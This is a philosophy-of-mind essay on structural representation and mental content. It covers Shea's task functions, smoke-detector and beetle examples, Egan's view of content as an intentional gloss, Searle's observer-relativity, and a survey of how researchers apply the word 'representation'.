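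The separation is genuine, since the fumes never affect the device. The other conditions are more doubtful. The alarm rings for as long as there is enough charge, and nothing compares one amount of charge with another, so the device isn't relation-sensitive. Its error detection is also limited, because it can register that there was no fire but not that the charge is wrong for the amount of fumes. With the weaker fan, the alarm would stop too soon after every fire, and the device would not register the mistake. Lee and Calder's version of the condition would also require the timer to correct the capacitor, but the timer only disconnects it.

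We could fix these problems without making the device much more sophisticated. Suppose two rooms each have such a capacitor, and a shared fan starts with the room whose capacitor has more charge. The fan's controls respond to a relation between two vehicles, and the fan starts in the right room because more charge goes with more fumes. A gas sensor near the floor could switch on when the fan stops, and make a capacitor charge faster in future if fumes remained in its room. This system would be sensitive to relations, work without contact with the fumes, and correct its own errors. It would still look like ordinary electrical engineering, so defenders can't rely on the flaws in Facchin's version.

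### Do such devices represent?

Lee and Calder suggest several replies to Facchin. Defenders could look for a fifth condition, though Lee and Calder admit that nobody has proposed a suitable one. Defenders could also describe the existing conditions in more detail, since the correspondence that a rat uses to plan a route seems much stronger than the one in a simple detector, or they could treat representation as a matter of degree. Rutar and colleagues argued in 2022 that structural similarity depends on how many relations a system can exploit, among other things, and that separation depends on how much internal stimulation drives the neural activity. On this view, the capacitor could be a very weak case of representation and the rat's map a much stronger one.

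Defenders could also accept that the smoke detector represents without concluding that guns represent their triggers, because, as Lee and Calder point out, Facchin's examples differ from ordinary detectors. A gun's firing pin can't do its job while separate from the trigger, and nothing in the gun checks whether the pin is in the right position.

Facchin objects that adding the timer and the strip doesn't change how the capacitor works, so if it was only a battery before, it shouldn't be a representation now. But whether something functions as a representation depends on what the rest of the system does with it. Driftwood on a beach can become a map when somebody starts to navigate by it, although the wood stays the same. A better objection is that Facchin's timer, unlike the fan that serves two rooms, doesn't use the correspondence between charge and fumes.

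Robert Rupert would exclude smoke detectors differently. He thinks detectors represent when they belong to systems that produce intelligent behaviour, partly through distinctively cognitive processing. Facchin finds this too vague and notes that predictive coding began as a way to compress data, with no essential link to cognition.

One could also object that if nothing passes the job description challenge, the challenge may be too hard. Facchin replies that he has argued only against structural representations. A calculator, for example, can't manipulate numbers directly, so it needs physical states that stand for its inputs and outputs. These states may meet the challenge even if structural representations don't.

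It is reasonable to reply that the smoke detector is a minimal case of representation, but calling it one explains little. Facchin says we can understand the device completely without the word. We do have to mention the fumes to explain why the same circuit works in one building and fails in another. But we can say that the charge matches the fumes only in the first building, without adding that it represents them.

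### What structure adds

Even if defenders could exclude every smoke detector, they would still have to answer Artiga's doubt about whether structure is what makes the rat's map a clear case of representation. Offline use is the strongest rival explanation, because representations seem especially suited to dealing with absent things. Richness is another rival, since Gallistel uses it to distinguish genuine representations from the rest.

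The tracking robot gives defenders a partial answer. Its touch sensor is active while the target is absent, but the sensor is a poor candidate for a representation because its activity doesn't seem to correspond to anything about the target. Offline activity alone is therefore not enough for representation. But the macaque's memory may need only one state, which records that a certain monkey has a powerful ally. If the macaque can use this state after the grooming has stopped, the state seems to represent the alliance without depending on relations to other states.

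Structure matters more when an animal has to work out something it hasn't stored. A rat could find food in the dark by remembering only to turn left, but this memory wouldn't help it choose between two other routes if something blocked the way. A set of states whose relations match the distances between places could help it choose. Defenders can therefore say that structure explains what some representations allow a system to do. This claim is weaker than the claim that structure makes them representations, but easier to defend.

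Artiga also doubts that the added conditions describe a single natural kind, whose properties would tend to occur together. Circadian clocks can keep time for several days without input from the environment, so they work offline, but they don't need a component that compares their states. Binding by synchrony and snapshot matching also have some of the added properties without the others. Artiga compares the stricter definitions to the concept of innateness, which Paul Griffiths criticised for combining developmental fixity, species nature and intended outcome, which can occur separately.

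Defenders could try to show that these properties tend to occur together in brains, or they could deny that a useful concept requires this. Pumps and ladders often occur separately, but it is useful to have a word for a fire engine because it uses them together. Similarly, relation-sensitivity and offline use together allow an animal to compare routes before it travels. This defence doesn't require richness or error detection, since an animal could compare two routes with a single operation and never find out that it chose badly. But the resulting concept would also cover the fan that compares the charge in two capacitors, so defenders would have to accept the fan's controls as a simple case of the same kind.

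## What fixes what a structure represents

If the controls of the fan that serves two rooms are a simple case of structural representation, the charges in the two capacitors should have some content. The capacitor with more charge corresponds to the room with more fumes. But that is also the room where the fire lasted longer, and probably the room that will cost more to repaint. We need a reason for saying that the charges represent the fumes rather than the duration of the fire or the cost of repainting.

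Maps raise the same problem. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto point out in *Similarity-Based Cognition* that a map whose layout mirrors Sydney's may also mirror New York City's, though perhaps less closely. If a map represents whatever it mirrors, this one represents both cities. Lee and Calder add that the map in a rat's hippocampus matches the rat's surroundings and very many other things in the universe. Counting only relations that the rat's brain responds to, which is part of Shea's answer to worries like Newman's, doesn't narrow the options enough. The delays between place cells might still match the distances between places, the time it takes to run between them, and the energy the rat uses on the way.

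Nelson Goodman raised two further difficulties in *Languages of Art* (1968). Resemblance is reflexive, so everything resembles itself. A map of Sydney matches its own layout perfectly and Sydney's only roughly, yet it represents Sydney rather than itself. Resemblance is also symmetric, so if one thing resembles another, the second resembles the first. Goodman observed that a painting may represent the Duke of Wellington, but the duke doesn't represent the painting.

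Defining correspondence as a homomorphism helps a little with symmetry. If a map has two dots for one town, a function can send the dots onto the towns but not the reverse, so the correspondence runs in one direction. But a map with exactly one dot for each town is just as much a map, and its correspondence runs both ways. Homomorphism is also still reflexive, because pairing each dot with itself preserves every relation among the dots.

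### Acting by means of a structure

A common answer is that a structure represents whatever the system uses it to act on. On this view, a map represents Sydney because visitors use it to get around the city, and Sydney doesn't represent the map even if each resembles the other. Nor does the map represent itself, since visitors don't use it to act on itself. These roles can be reversed. If a museum's only copy of an old map had a hole in it, a restorer might walk the town's streets to work out what the missing piece looked like. The town would then be standing in for the map, as we should expect if use determines the target.

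This answer also explains why the capacitors' charges are about fumes, since the fan removes fumes and has no effect on the cost of paint. But a system usually acts on something with many properties. A rat on its way to food covers a distance, passes through light and shade, and uses up energy. To find out which of these factors its map represents, we need to know what counts as success for the rat and which of these factors that success depends on.

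### From a stabilised outcome to a content

Shea answers this with the notion of a task function. A task function is an outcome that a system produces robustly, meaning in varied circumstances, and that natural selection, learning, the system's own persistence or a designer has stabilised. For a rat that finds its way to food, his account works as follows:

1. The rat can reach a place T from many starting points and by many routes, so reaching T is a robust outcome.
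2. When the rat reached T in the past, it found food there, and this reinforced its disposition to go to T. Reaching T is therefore a task function. We can establish this without assuming that the rat represents anything.
3. The rat compares routes by how soon their sequences of place cells finish, so its processing is sensitive to a relation between the cells.
4. This relation corresponds to many relations in the world. We keep only the correspondences that help to explain how the rat reaches T and why its disposition to do so became stable.
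5. We discard any correspondence that explains this only by way of another. Whatever is left gives the content.

The last step can rule out even a very close match. Suppose that while the rat was learning, the delays between its place cells matched differences in brightness more accurately than they matched distances. Brightness could explain the rat's choice of an efficient route only because places that differed more in brightness happened to be further apart. Distance explains the choice directly, because the efficient route is the shorter one whatever the lighting. Shea calls a correspondence "unmediated" if it explains success without relying on such a correlation, and he concludes that the delays represent distance.

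When one place cell activates another, this represents that the two cells' places are near each other. Which places these are depends on where each cell fires as the rat moves around. But Shea thinks a new cell whose firing isn't tied to a place could get its content entirely from its connections to other cells, just as an unlabelled dot on a map can represent a village through its position relative to London.

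Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives an extreme example of a correspondence that this account excludes. Suppose that the distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, and that the frog's brain is sensitive to the distances between the patterns. The match still doesn't help to explain how the frog catches food or avoids predators. If the asteroids moved and the match disappeared, the frog would do just as well, so the patterns don't represent the asteroids.

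The asteroids are excluded because they are irrelevant, not because the match arose by chance. Shea describes a repeating cycle of ten brain states that happens to correspond to ten stages in the life of a perennial plant. If an animal began to use the time between brain states to work out the time between the plant's stages, the correspondence could determine content, even though the plant had no part in producing it.

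### Flies and small dark things

Frogs have long been a test case for theories that derive content from biological function. When a fly sets off one of a frog's bug-detector cells, the frog's tongue darts at it, but the frog will also snap at a pellet on a fine wire. Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that if the small dark things in the frog's evolutionary past were always flies, we can't use natural selection to decide whether the cell represents flies or small dark things. Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and that frogs survived because what they caught was nutritious, not because it was small and dark. The pattern of light on the retina isn't the content either, because it helps explain the catch only through its connection with the fly.

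Karen Neander disagrees. She thinks the content of such states depends on what the animal can discriminate, so a frog that snaps at a small dark pellet hasn't misrepresented it. Her view fits the work of scientists who study how toads recognise prey. Shea answers that these scientists are explaining how the toad tracks its prey, while he wants content to explain why its behaviour succeeds. He also gives little weight to intuitions about what such simple states represent.

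Shea's account has some surprising consequences. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimus, which climb hills at dusk because the red of the setting sun attracts them. This keeps them away from the snorfs, predators that hunt only in the valleys. Pietroski thinks the kimus obviously represent redness, not the absence of snorfs, which living kimus have never encountered. On Shea's account, though, a simple enough kimu represents the direction that is free of snorfs.

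Some indeterminacy remains even on Shea's account. "Fly" and "flying nutritious object" explain the frog's success equally well. The rat's map might represent absolute positions or positions relative to landmarks, and several slightly different scales of distance might explain its routes equally well. Shea considers this indeterminacy appropriate for simple systems. That seems right, because nothing the frog does depends on whether its cell represents flies or flying food. It would be a more serious problem if the account left open whether the cell represents flies or asteroids.

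### One map and two towns

An account of content also has to explain how a representation can be wrong. Suppose a traveller has a map of Easton that shows the market 200 metres north of the station. The traveller gets off at Weston by mistake and follows the map, but Weston's market is 500 metres south of the station. The map misrepresents Weston only if something makes Weston its target without also changing its content to fit Weston.

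Robert Cummins holds that a structure's form determines what it depicts, while its use determines what it is applied to. The traveller's map depicts a market north of a station, and the traveller applies it to a town that isn't laid out that way. In *Form and Content in Mental Representation*, Simms (2004) describes this as the view that content is intrinsic to a representation. The view bears on whether representation explains cognition or the reverse. If the map has its content independently of what the traveller does, that content can help explain why the traveller walks north. If walking north is part of what gives the map its content, the explanation risks being circular.

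A drawback of Cummins's view is that the map depicts Easton no more than it depicts any other town with the same layout. Only the map's application can single out one of them. Simms argues that representations that don't resemble their objects are better at keeping track of individuals as they change, and that cognition probably needs both kinds. For example, the name "Easton" printed on the map would still refer to Easton if the town moved its market.

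Jonny Lee separates the problem of why a structure has any content at all, which Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin call the hard problem of content, from the problem of why it has one content rather than another. Lee and Calder adopt this division and describe two ways to solve the second problem. A hybrid account uses structure to explain why something is a representation, and uses another theory, such as one based on biological function, to explain what it represents. A task-oriented account derives the content from how the structure guides action.

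Lee and Calder illustrate the task-oriented approach with a rat that has learned one maze and is now running through another. The target of its map is the new maze, but the content is the layout of the old one, and the map is accurate to the extent that the two overlap. Similarly, the target of the traveller's map is Weston, and its content is the layout Weston would need to have for the map to lead the traveller to the market. Unlike on Cummins's view, content here depends on how the system uses the structure. For a traveller who always took the top of a map to be south, the same marks would represent the market as south of the station.

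Piccinini (2022), in *Situated Neural Representations*, argues that feedback from an organism's interaction with its surroundings shapes its neural representations and gives them their content. On this account, an animal that had learned its way around Easton would have a map shaped by Easton. If it then moved to Weston, the map would misrepresent Weston until enough failures had reshaped it. There may be no exact moment at which the map's content changes, but that is a problem only if content has to be perfectly determinate.

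The example is less straightforward for Shea. If each dot stands for a particular place in Easton, the map is still accurate about Easton, and the traveller has used it in the wrong town. If a dot stands for something like "the station around here", the map is wrong about Weston. Shea raises the same question about place cells, which might stand for particular places or for places around the rat now. He leaves open whether such a simple system can make this distinction.

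### Fit without truth

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto think that the question of which town a map represents distracts from the harder question of why it represents anything. They accept that similarities between brains and their surroundings help animals succeed. But they argue that a structure can match its target better or worse without describing the target as being a certain way, which it would have to do to be true or false. For example, if we work out the moon's position from the level of the tide, our conclusion may be false, but it doesn't follow that the tide itself represents the moon correctly or incorrectly.

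Segundo-Ortin and Hutto imagine a system that has to open a lock with a set of keys, only one of which fits. When a key won't turn, the system registers the resistance and tries another. Its success depends on a structural match, and it detects and corrects its failures, but it doesn't need to represent the lock as being any particular way. The example is a response to Lee, who had argued that a system's ability to detect a mismatch gives us a reason to ascribe content to it. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto argue that an action can fail because the system is badly aligned with its surroundings, without the system having represented anything falsely. Hutto and Myin think that content appears only where social practices provide standards for getting things right.

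Lee and Calder agree that similarity alone isn't enough for content, and argue that content comes from the role a structure plays in a task. A tourist's success in getting around London depends on how well a map of the Underground matches the network, so calling the map accurate helps explain why the tourist arrives. They think the same explanation works for the map in a rat's brain. If somebody insists that only people can give things content, Lee and Calder are willing to call what the rat's map has "schmontent" instead, since it would explain the same things.

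Miłkowski goes further in *The Hard Problem Of Content* (2015), arguing that theories of meaning had solved the problem long before Hutto and Myin named it. He also accuses them of a double standard. They accept that language has content, but explaining how a sentence can be true or false is just as hard as explaining how a brain state can. If they applied the same standard to both, they would have to accept mental representations or deny that sentences have meaning. Hutto and Myin could answer that social practices make the difference, but they would then have to explain how those practices produce content.

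Task functions supply a standard of success, which similarity lacks. In the earlier route-chooser example, a total delay of 6 for the 4-unit route was a poor match but still led to the right choice, while a total of 8 did not. The task therefore determines which matches are good enough. But a lock also sets such a standard, since a key either turns in it or doesn't. If we want to say that maps have content and keys don't, content must require more than a standard of success.

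A more important difference is that the rat can compare routes before it takes any of them. An error in its map can explain why it chose badly, whereas the system with the keys can find out whether a key fits only by trying it. This makes it more useful to call the rat's map inaccurate, though it won't satisfy someone who thinks that even a stand-in for absent places lacks content. Lee and Calder are probably right that little in the science of navigation depends on which side is right. The question matters more if we hope that maps in the brain will explain how a thought about Ohio can be true.

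### What remains of Lee and Calder's five objections

Lee and Calder discuss five sources of objection, one of which is content, and believe that defenders can answer them all. The a priori objection is that it makes no sense to say that part of a brain represents something. Max Bennett and Peter Hacker argue that psychological terms apply to whole animals, not to their parts. Lee and Calder reply that a whole and its parts can have the same property, as when a planet and its atoms both rotate. They also suggest that scientists may extend a word to new cases when they discover relevant similarities. This seems a sufficient answer, because the objection relies on past usage, which can change.

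The function objection, which Facchin presses with his smoke detector example, still has some force because the replies Lee and Calder suggest need more detail. The content objection is partly resolved. Task functions greatly reduce the number of things a structure could represent, but it is still disputed whether success and failure at a task are enough for truth and falsity.

The other two objections concern scientific evidence. According to the best theory objection, a theory without representations may explain cognition better. Its supporters often cite the Watt governor, a device that keeps an engine running at a steady speed. As the engine speeds up, a pair of spinning weighted arms gradually closes a valve, which slows the engine. Equations for how the parts affect one another predict what the device will do, whether or not we say that the angle of the arms represents the engine's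 speed.

Lee and Calder describe an attempt to extend this approach to reasoning. Stephen and colleagues asked people to work out which way a gear would turn in a system of connected gears. With practice, people discovered they could just count the gears, and an analysis based on dynamical equations predicted when they would switch to counting. Lee and Calder regard such equations as useful for modeling neural activity, but not as a replacement for representations. Predicting when people will start to count doesn't explain how counting gives them the right answer.

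The interpretation objection arises even when everyone agrees on the best theory. For instance, two scientists might both accept predictive coding and disagree about whether the internal models it posits are structural representations. A better definition of content would help them state their disagreement, but they would still need to find out whether anything in the brain uses the relations among its states.

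## Whether the content belongs to the system or to its interpreter

Two scientists could agree on which states a rat's brain compares and how the comparison gets the rat to its food, and still disagree about whether those states mean anything apart from what scientists say about them. John Searle gave the best-known argument that they don't. He distinguished features that things have regardless of us from features they have only relative to people who use or describe them. A bathtub has its mass regardless of us, but it is a bathtub only because people use it for baths.

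In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle argued that symbols, like bathtubs, are what they are only because somebody assigns them that role. A physicist can measure five volts at some point in a chip, but no measurement will show that five volts is a 1, or that it is a symbol at all. He concluded that nobody could discover that the brain is a digital computer, although people could choose to interpret it as one.

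Searle illustrated this with the wall behind him, in which so many molecules are moving that some pattern of movement presumably has the same structure as the word processor WordStar. This resembles Putnam's argument about computation and can be answered similarly, because nothing in the wall uses that pattern. Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but he thought a deeper problem would remain, because even in a machine with the right causal structure, it is people who treat the states as symbols.

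Searle's argument shows that a purely physical description of a state leaves out what the state stands for. But a purely physical description of an animal also leaves out which of its organs is a kidney, and biologists don't make something a kidney by calling it one. Searle's answer, in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), was that functions are also observer-relative. The heart pumps blood whatever we think, but in his view we call pumping its function only because we value survival. A realist about content therefore has to show that something can count as success for a system without anybody valuing it.

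### The computed function and the gloss

Frances Egan leaves more to the system than Searle does. Egan (2014), in *How to Think about Mental Content*, starts from an idea of Robert Cummins, which one can picture as a bridge with two spans. The lower span is a physical process, and the upper span is a mathematical function. At each end, a tower connects a physical state to a number. Suppose that when a circuit receives 2 volts and 3 volts, it produces 5 volts. Let I be the interpretation that pairs each voltage with a number. The circuit computes addition if, whenever inputs p₁ and p₂ cause output p₃,

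I(p₃) = I(p₁) + I(p₂).

We can run the circuit and interpret its output, or interpret its inputs and add the numbers ourselves, and we get 5 either way.

Shea warns against confusing this mapping with the structural correspondence between a map and a town, because the mapping concerns the steps of a computation, while the correspondence concerns relations among vehicles that the computation itself uses. The adder has to turn 2 and 3 into 5, but it doesn't have to respond to one voltage being higher than the other.

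Egan applies the idea to Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's theory of how we reach for things. According to the theory, the brain works out the hand's position from the joint angles and other bodily signals, subtracts it from the target's position, and converts the difference into changes in the joint angles. If the hand is at (10, 20) and a cup is at (30, 50), the difference is (20, 30). A sailor who knew the positions of the ship and a buried treasure relative to the home port could use the same subtraction to set a course for the treasure.

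Egan calls the vectors mathematical content. She considers the computed function essential to the theory, because it determines what kind of mechanism the theory describes. The hand and the cup belong to the cognitive content, which she places outside the theory proper, in an "intentional gloss". The gloss is an informal description that connects the mathematics with the ability we wanted to explain. It also lets us describe some runs of the mechanism as mistakes.

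One of her reasons is that a mechanism could keep its function while serving a different ability. David Marr described a filter in the visual system that helps find sharp changes in light intensity. The same filter might process sound in another part of the brain, and we would then describe its states as about sound. Another reason is that no causal or structural relation picks out a single everyday content. The theorist chooses a content partly because it is easy to follow and suits the ability under study.

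Egan illustrates this with a story about a textbook. A visual mechanism called Visua has states that covary with the edges of objects. On Twin Earth, where light behaves differently, a physical duplicate of Visua has states that covary with shadows, and tracking shadows helps the organisms there see. A publisher wants one textbook for both planets, so the author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a property that covers both edges and shadows. Sales on Earth fall because readers now need an appendix explaining how edgedows help anyone see. Egan concludes that "edge" was used for the convenience of local readers, and that "edgedow" is just as scientifically respectable.

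Egan developed the view in the book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). Her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* reduces it to three claims: no special relation has to hold between a mental state and what it is about, the state could have had a different content or none, and people always attribute content for some purpose. But the theory proper also has what she calls an ecological component, which includes correlations between internal states and things in the organism's normal surroundings. The theory therefore includes the fact that Visua's states covary with edges on Earth, and only the further statement that they mean "edge" is a gloss.

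Egan compares even mathematical content to measurement, as Orlandi (2026) explains in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*. When an object is at 20 °C, the number 20 only locates its temperature on a scale and isn't in the object. Similarly, Egan sees little point in asking whether neurons really represent a particular vector. Orlandi wonders whether mathematical content in this sense still deserves to be called content. Michael Kirchhoff, in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, accuses Egan of mistaking the computational model for the system it models. The comparison with measurement is a good defence against that charge, but it makes the two kinds of content more alike, since both are now descriptions that people choose for convenience. The main remaining difference is that the computed function is supposed to be the same in every environment.

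### One circuit in two places

Suppose two populations of beetles have the same neural circuit. It stores one level of activity for the patch of ground to the left of the burrow and another for the patch to the right. Each level rises by one unit for every minute the sun shines on its patch. After dark, the circuit compares the two levels and sends the beetle to the patch with the higher level. Today the levels are 50 for the left and 30 for the right, so the beetles go left.

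One population lives on a cold mountain, where the beetles need warmth at night and stones that have had more sun are usually warmer. The other lives in a mild valley, where warmth makes no difference but flowers that have had more sun usually hold more nectar. The circuit has persisted on the mountain because it led beetles to warm stones, and in the valley because it led them to nectar.

The circuit has the same parts in both places, goes through the same states and computes the same function, finding the larger of two numbers. Its levels also match minutes of sun in both places. But on the mountain the beetles survive because a higher level goes with a warmer patch, while in the valley they survive because a higher level goes with more nectar.

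Going left can also turn out badly for different reasons in mountain and valley beetles. If the stones on the left are pale and those on the right are dark, the right-hand patch may be warmer despite 20 minutes less sun. A mountain beetle that goes left will then have a cold night, but a valley beetle won't be harmed. If something has eaten the flowers on the left, a valley beetle that goes there will go hungry, but a mountain beetle will lose nothing.

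These differences are in the world, since the beetles would be just as cold or hungry if no biologist had ever visited them. Now suppose the beetles stay on the mountain and only the description changes. One biologist writes that the levels represent warmth, because she wants to explain why the beetles survive. Another writes that they represent minutes of sun, because he wants to explain how the circuit works. Our choice between these descriptions doesn't affect the beetles.

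Egan's case for treating content as a gloss depends on this second kind of change. Visua tracks edges on Earth while its duplicate tracks shadows on Twin Earth, but this shows only that content can vary with the environment, which a realist would expect. The author's switch from "edge" to "edgedow", by contrast, changes the description and nothing on either planet. For the beetles, "more sun" is the equivalent of "edgedow", since it fits both populations.

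Egan gives a similar account of the frog in a reply to a reader of her precis. A theorist may say that the frog's state means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", depending on whether she wants to explain the frog's place in its environment, its survival or the workings of its prey-catching mechanism. She can still get the content wrong in each case, because her interests help to select the question but don't settle the answer. A biologist who said that the beetles' levels represented moonlight would be wrong whatever she was trying to explain. The driftwood's content depends on observers much more strongly, since the driftwood has no content at all until somebody uses it as a map.

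In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir questions whether even the computed function stays the same when the interpretation changes. He describes an electronic gate whose output voltage is high if at least one input voltage is high. The gate computes OR if we count a high voltage as 1, but AND if we count a low voltage as 1.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 | If low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
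| low | low | low | 0 OR 0 = 0 | 1 AND 1 = 1 |
| low | high | high | 0 OR 1 = 1 | 1 AND 0 = 0 |
| high | low | high | 1 OR 0 = 1 | 0 AND 1 = 0 |
| high | high | high | 1 OR 1 = 1 | 0 AND 0 = 0 |

Shagrir connects the gate to a robot arm in two ways. In the first setup, each input is high when there is pressure on its side of the grasping surface, left or right, and the output is high when there is pressure on at least one side. OR explains how the arm moves in this case. In the second setup, each input is low when there is pressure on its side, and the output is low when there is pressure on both sides, so the explanation is AND. Shagrir thinks that what the voltages represent outside the gate determines which function it computes. If so, Egan can't treat the function as part of the theory and the outside content as a gloss.

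Egan could answer that the arms differ in their wiring, which we can describe without mentioning content. This would keep content out of the theory, but it would also mean that the function depends on the gate's surroundings, just as whether Visua represents edges or shadows depends on Visua's surroundings. She would then have less reason to treat the function as essential and the everyday content as optional. The arms don't support Searle either, because they differ in how their parts are connected, which doesn't depend on how anyone describes them.

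### Relative to a system but not to an observer

Something can be relative without being relative to an observer. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs and harmless to most people, so whether it is a poison depends on who eats it, not on anyone's opinion. Realists can say that content is relative in the same way. The beetles' levels stand for warmth relative to life on the mountain and for nectar relative to life in the valley.

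Orlandi makes this kind of reply to Egan. A state that represents one thing in a toad might represent something else, or nothing, in another system, but it doesn't follow that the toad's state lacks genuine meaning. Orlandi compares the state to an aneroid barometer, which can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge depending on its context. This comparison is risky because people decide what a barometer is used for. The beetles are a better example, since nobody decided what their circuit is for.

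Realists can point to four marks of content that belongs to a system. Some component responds to the relation between vehicles, the system does better when that relation fits the world, the system's own history determines what counts as doing better, and errors leave the system worse off. Egan can accept all four as facts, so their support for realism depends on what each one adds.

The component that compares the beetles' levels would work the same way if nobody knew about it. Its presence is a reason to think that the beetles use the relation between the levels, whereas nothing in Searle's wall uses the relations between its molecules. Egan already includes such processes in the theory proper. But the component responds identically on the mountain and in the valley, so we can't use it to determine what the levels are about.

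We learn more from how success depends on fit. An experimenter on the mountain could apply the intervention test by putting pale stones on the sunnier patches and dark stones on the shadier ones. The levels would match the minutes of sun as well as before but would match warmth less closely, and more beetles would be cold. Survival on the mountain therefore depends on the fit with warmth, and on sun only because sun warms the stones. In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan (2020) replies to such arguments that the correlation already explains the success. We can call a state a representation of warmth as shorthand, but in her view the label adds nothing essential to the explanation.

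Shea answers that correlations don't explain why some outcomes should count as successes. Egan takes the standard of success from whatever ability the theorist set out to explain, such as seeing what is where, while Shea takes it from task functions, which depend on what evolution, learning or survival has stabilised. This mark is the most important of the four, because a realist also needs it to answer Searle. If circuits that sent mountain beetles to cold patches became rare, that happened whether or not anybody values the beetles' survival. The outcome that made the other circuits common doesn't depend on us, even if "success" is our word for it.

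Egan objects to how Shea then selects one content from among the things that correlate with a state, though she doesn't deny that mechanisms can have evolutionary explanations. He prefers the condition that explains success directly. Egan thinks this choice depends on our preference for simple and transparent explanations. The frog's cell correlates with flies, with small dark things and with nutritious flying objects, and as far as she can see, none of these relations is objectively more direct than the others.

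In reply, Shea describes a rat with a place cell that fires at a location L, where the floor also has a black dot. Setting off in a certain direction led the rat to food because the rat was at L, and the dot made no difference. Similarly, heavier objects are often bigger, but their mass tips the scales. On this view, content depends on what caused a disposition to persist, regardless of how easy the explanation is to follow.

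This is a good answer about the dot, which caused nothing relevant, but it is less decisive about the beetles, because the sun helps keep them alive by warming the stones. Shea could say that sunshine matters only because it warms the stones. But warm stones matter only because they warm the beetle, and a warm body matters only because it keeps the beetle's muscles or digestion working. All of these are objective causes, and it isn't obvious that any objective fact makes one of them the content. Egan's argument is strongest here, but it still leaves only a few candidates, and our interests can't add others, such as moonlight.

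The last mark is error that harms the system. A beetle that chooses the pale stones loses heat, and if it can register the cold, the error is system-detectable and the beetle could use it to correct its levels. Egan allows that states can misrepresent, but only relative to a task that somebody wants to explain. She would probably say, without mentioning misrepresentation, that the circuit worked as usual, but on this occasion more sun did not go with more warmth, so the beetle went to the colder patch.

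That explanation fully accounts for one night. A realist might add that a faulty light sensor, a passing biologist's shadow and a pale stone can all have the same result, because each can make the levels rank the patches in a different order from their warmth. "Misrepresentation" is a name for what these cases have in common. But Egan could describe the same pattern as a mismatch.

Shea says that someone who accepts all of this is disputing only the label "representation". Egan denies that the dispute is verbal, because she thinks a state is accurate or inaccurate only relative to a gloss. More generally, she keeps meaning out of the theory because cognitive science is supposed to explain how meaning fits into the natural world, and it can't do that by assuming states that already have meaning. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats content as basic, but it has less force against Shea,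 who tries to explain content in terms of causes and history.

### Positions between realism and the gloss

Dimitri Coelho Mollo defends an intermediate position in *Deflationary Realism* (2022). On his view, we first understand representation from public examples, such as people using maps. Cognitive scientists then extend the same model to the brain, because they also want to explain how a system deals successfully with its surroundings. The extended model is idealised, so it doesn't match the brain in every respect, but it can still describe something real, just as a model that treats a planet as a single point is right about its orbit and wrong about its size.

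On this view, the beetles' stored levels would count as a representation because they work enough like a written record. There might be no exact answer to whether they represent sunshine, warm stones or warm beetles, because exactness is a feature of the written records on which we based the model. This makes the indeterminacy much less of a problem for Shea's account, without making the content observer-relative. But it is hard to say which features of the model are idealisations. If being true or false is one of them, deflationary realism becomes hard to distinguish from Egan's view.

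Other critics accept part of what Egan says. Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, agrees that mathematical content is important and neglected, but rejects her claim that cognitive content is only a gloss. Heemskerk, in *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, describes the gloss as a way to market one's research that no theoretical principles govern. This is a little unfair to Egan, who says that how a state is used, its surroundings and the ability under study all limit what a theorist can sensibly say about that state.

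Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that Egan's position is unstable because she is a realist about vehicles but not about their content. Researchers find a vehicle by looking for neural signals that correlate with something, such as a feature of a stimulus. They provisionally take the signal to represent that feature, then revise their accounts of the vehicle and its content together. For example, they may decide that the timing of the signals matters rather than their rate. Mace and Roskies suspect that Egan will have to either accept realism about content or give up realism about vehicles.

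In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that stimulus features are "objective determinants of content, not content itself". She seems right that a provisional content can help researchers find a vehicle without remaining in the finished theory, since a hypothesis can lead to a discovery and then be dropped. But she also shares a lot with realists. Both think objective facts limit a state's content, and they disagree about whether those facts are enough to fix it.

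### How researchers use the word

If scientists supply content as a gloss, we might expect them to do so freely. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tested how readily researchers apply the word "representation" to particular cases. They sent 14,338 recruitment emails and advertised online, and 736 people completed the survey. After excluding some participants, they analysed only neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers, about 520 people judging by the degrees of freedom in their statistics.

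Each participant read four descriptions of experiments in which researchers recorded a brain's response to pictures, including faces. For each one, they rated six statements from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"): that the brain activity represented the stimulus, carried information about it, was about it, responded to it, processed it or identified it. Favela and Machery registered their hypotheses in advance and set a strict significance threshold of p < 0.005.

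In the first study, some participants read about a single neuron and others about a whole brain area. Neuroscientists and psychologists agreed that the activity responded to faces, processed them and carried information about them. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that the activity represented faces, and their answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting between strong agreement and strong disagreement. Which statement participants rated accounted for about 20% of the variation in the ratings, while whether they read about a neuron or an area made no significant difference.

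The second study compared an area that responded only to faces with one that also responded to houses. Across all six statements, participants agreed more when the area was specific to faces, though specificity explained only about 3% of the variation. For "represents" alone, specificity had a significant effect on psychologists, of about 0.3 standard deviations, but not on neuroscientists. In the third study, Favela and Machery told some participants that the area belonged to a larger network for recognising faces. They found no evidence that this affected how participants applied the word "represents", although in most philosophical theories, how a system uses an area's activity matters to whether that activity represents anything.

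In Favela and Machery's fourth study, a brain area that normally responded to faces responded once to a house. They had predicted that scientists would be willing to call this a misrepresentation, but neuroscientists and psychologists tended to disagree that it was one. Philosophers were less reluctant to call it that. Yet the overwhelming majority in all three fields answered yes when asked whether cognition involves representations.

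Favela and Machery suggest that the concept of representation is too imprecise to settle disputes about what the brain represents, and that scientists may need to reform it or stop using it. Their *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"* also mentions the possibility of accepting the imprecision, as biologists have done with the concept of the gene.

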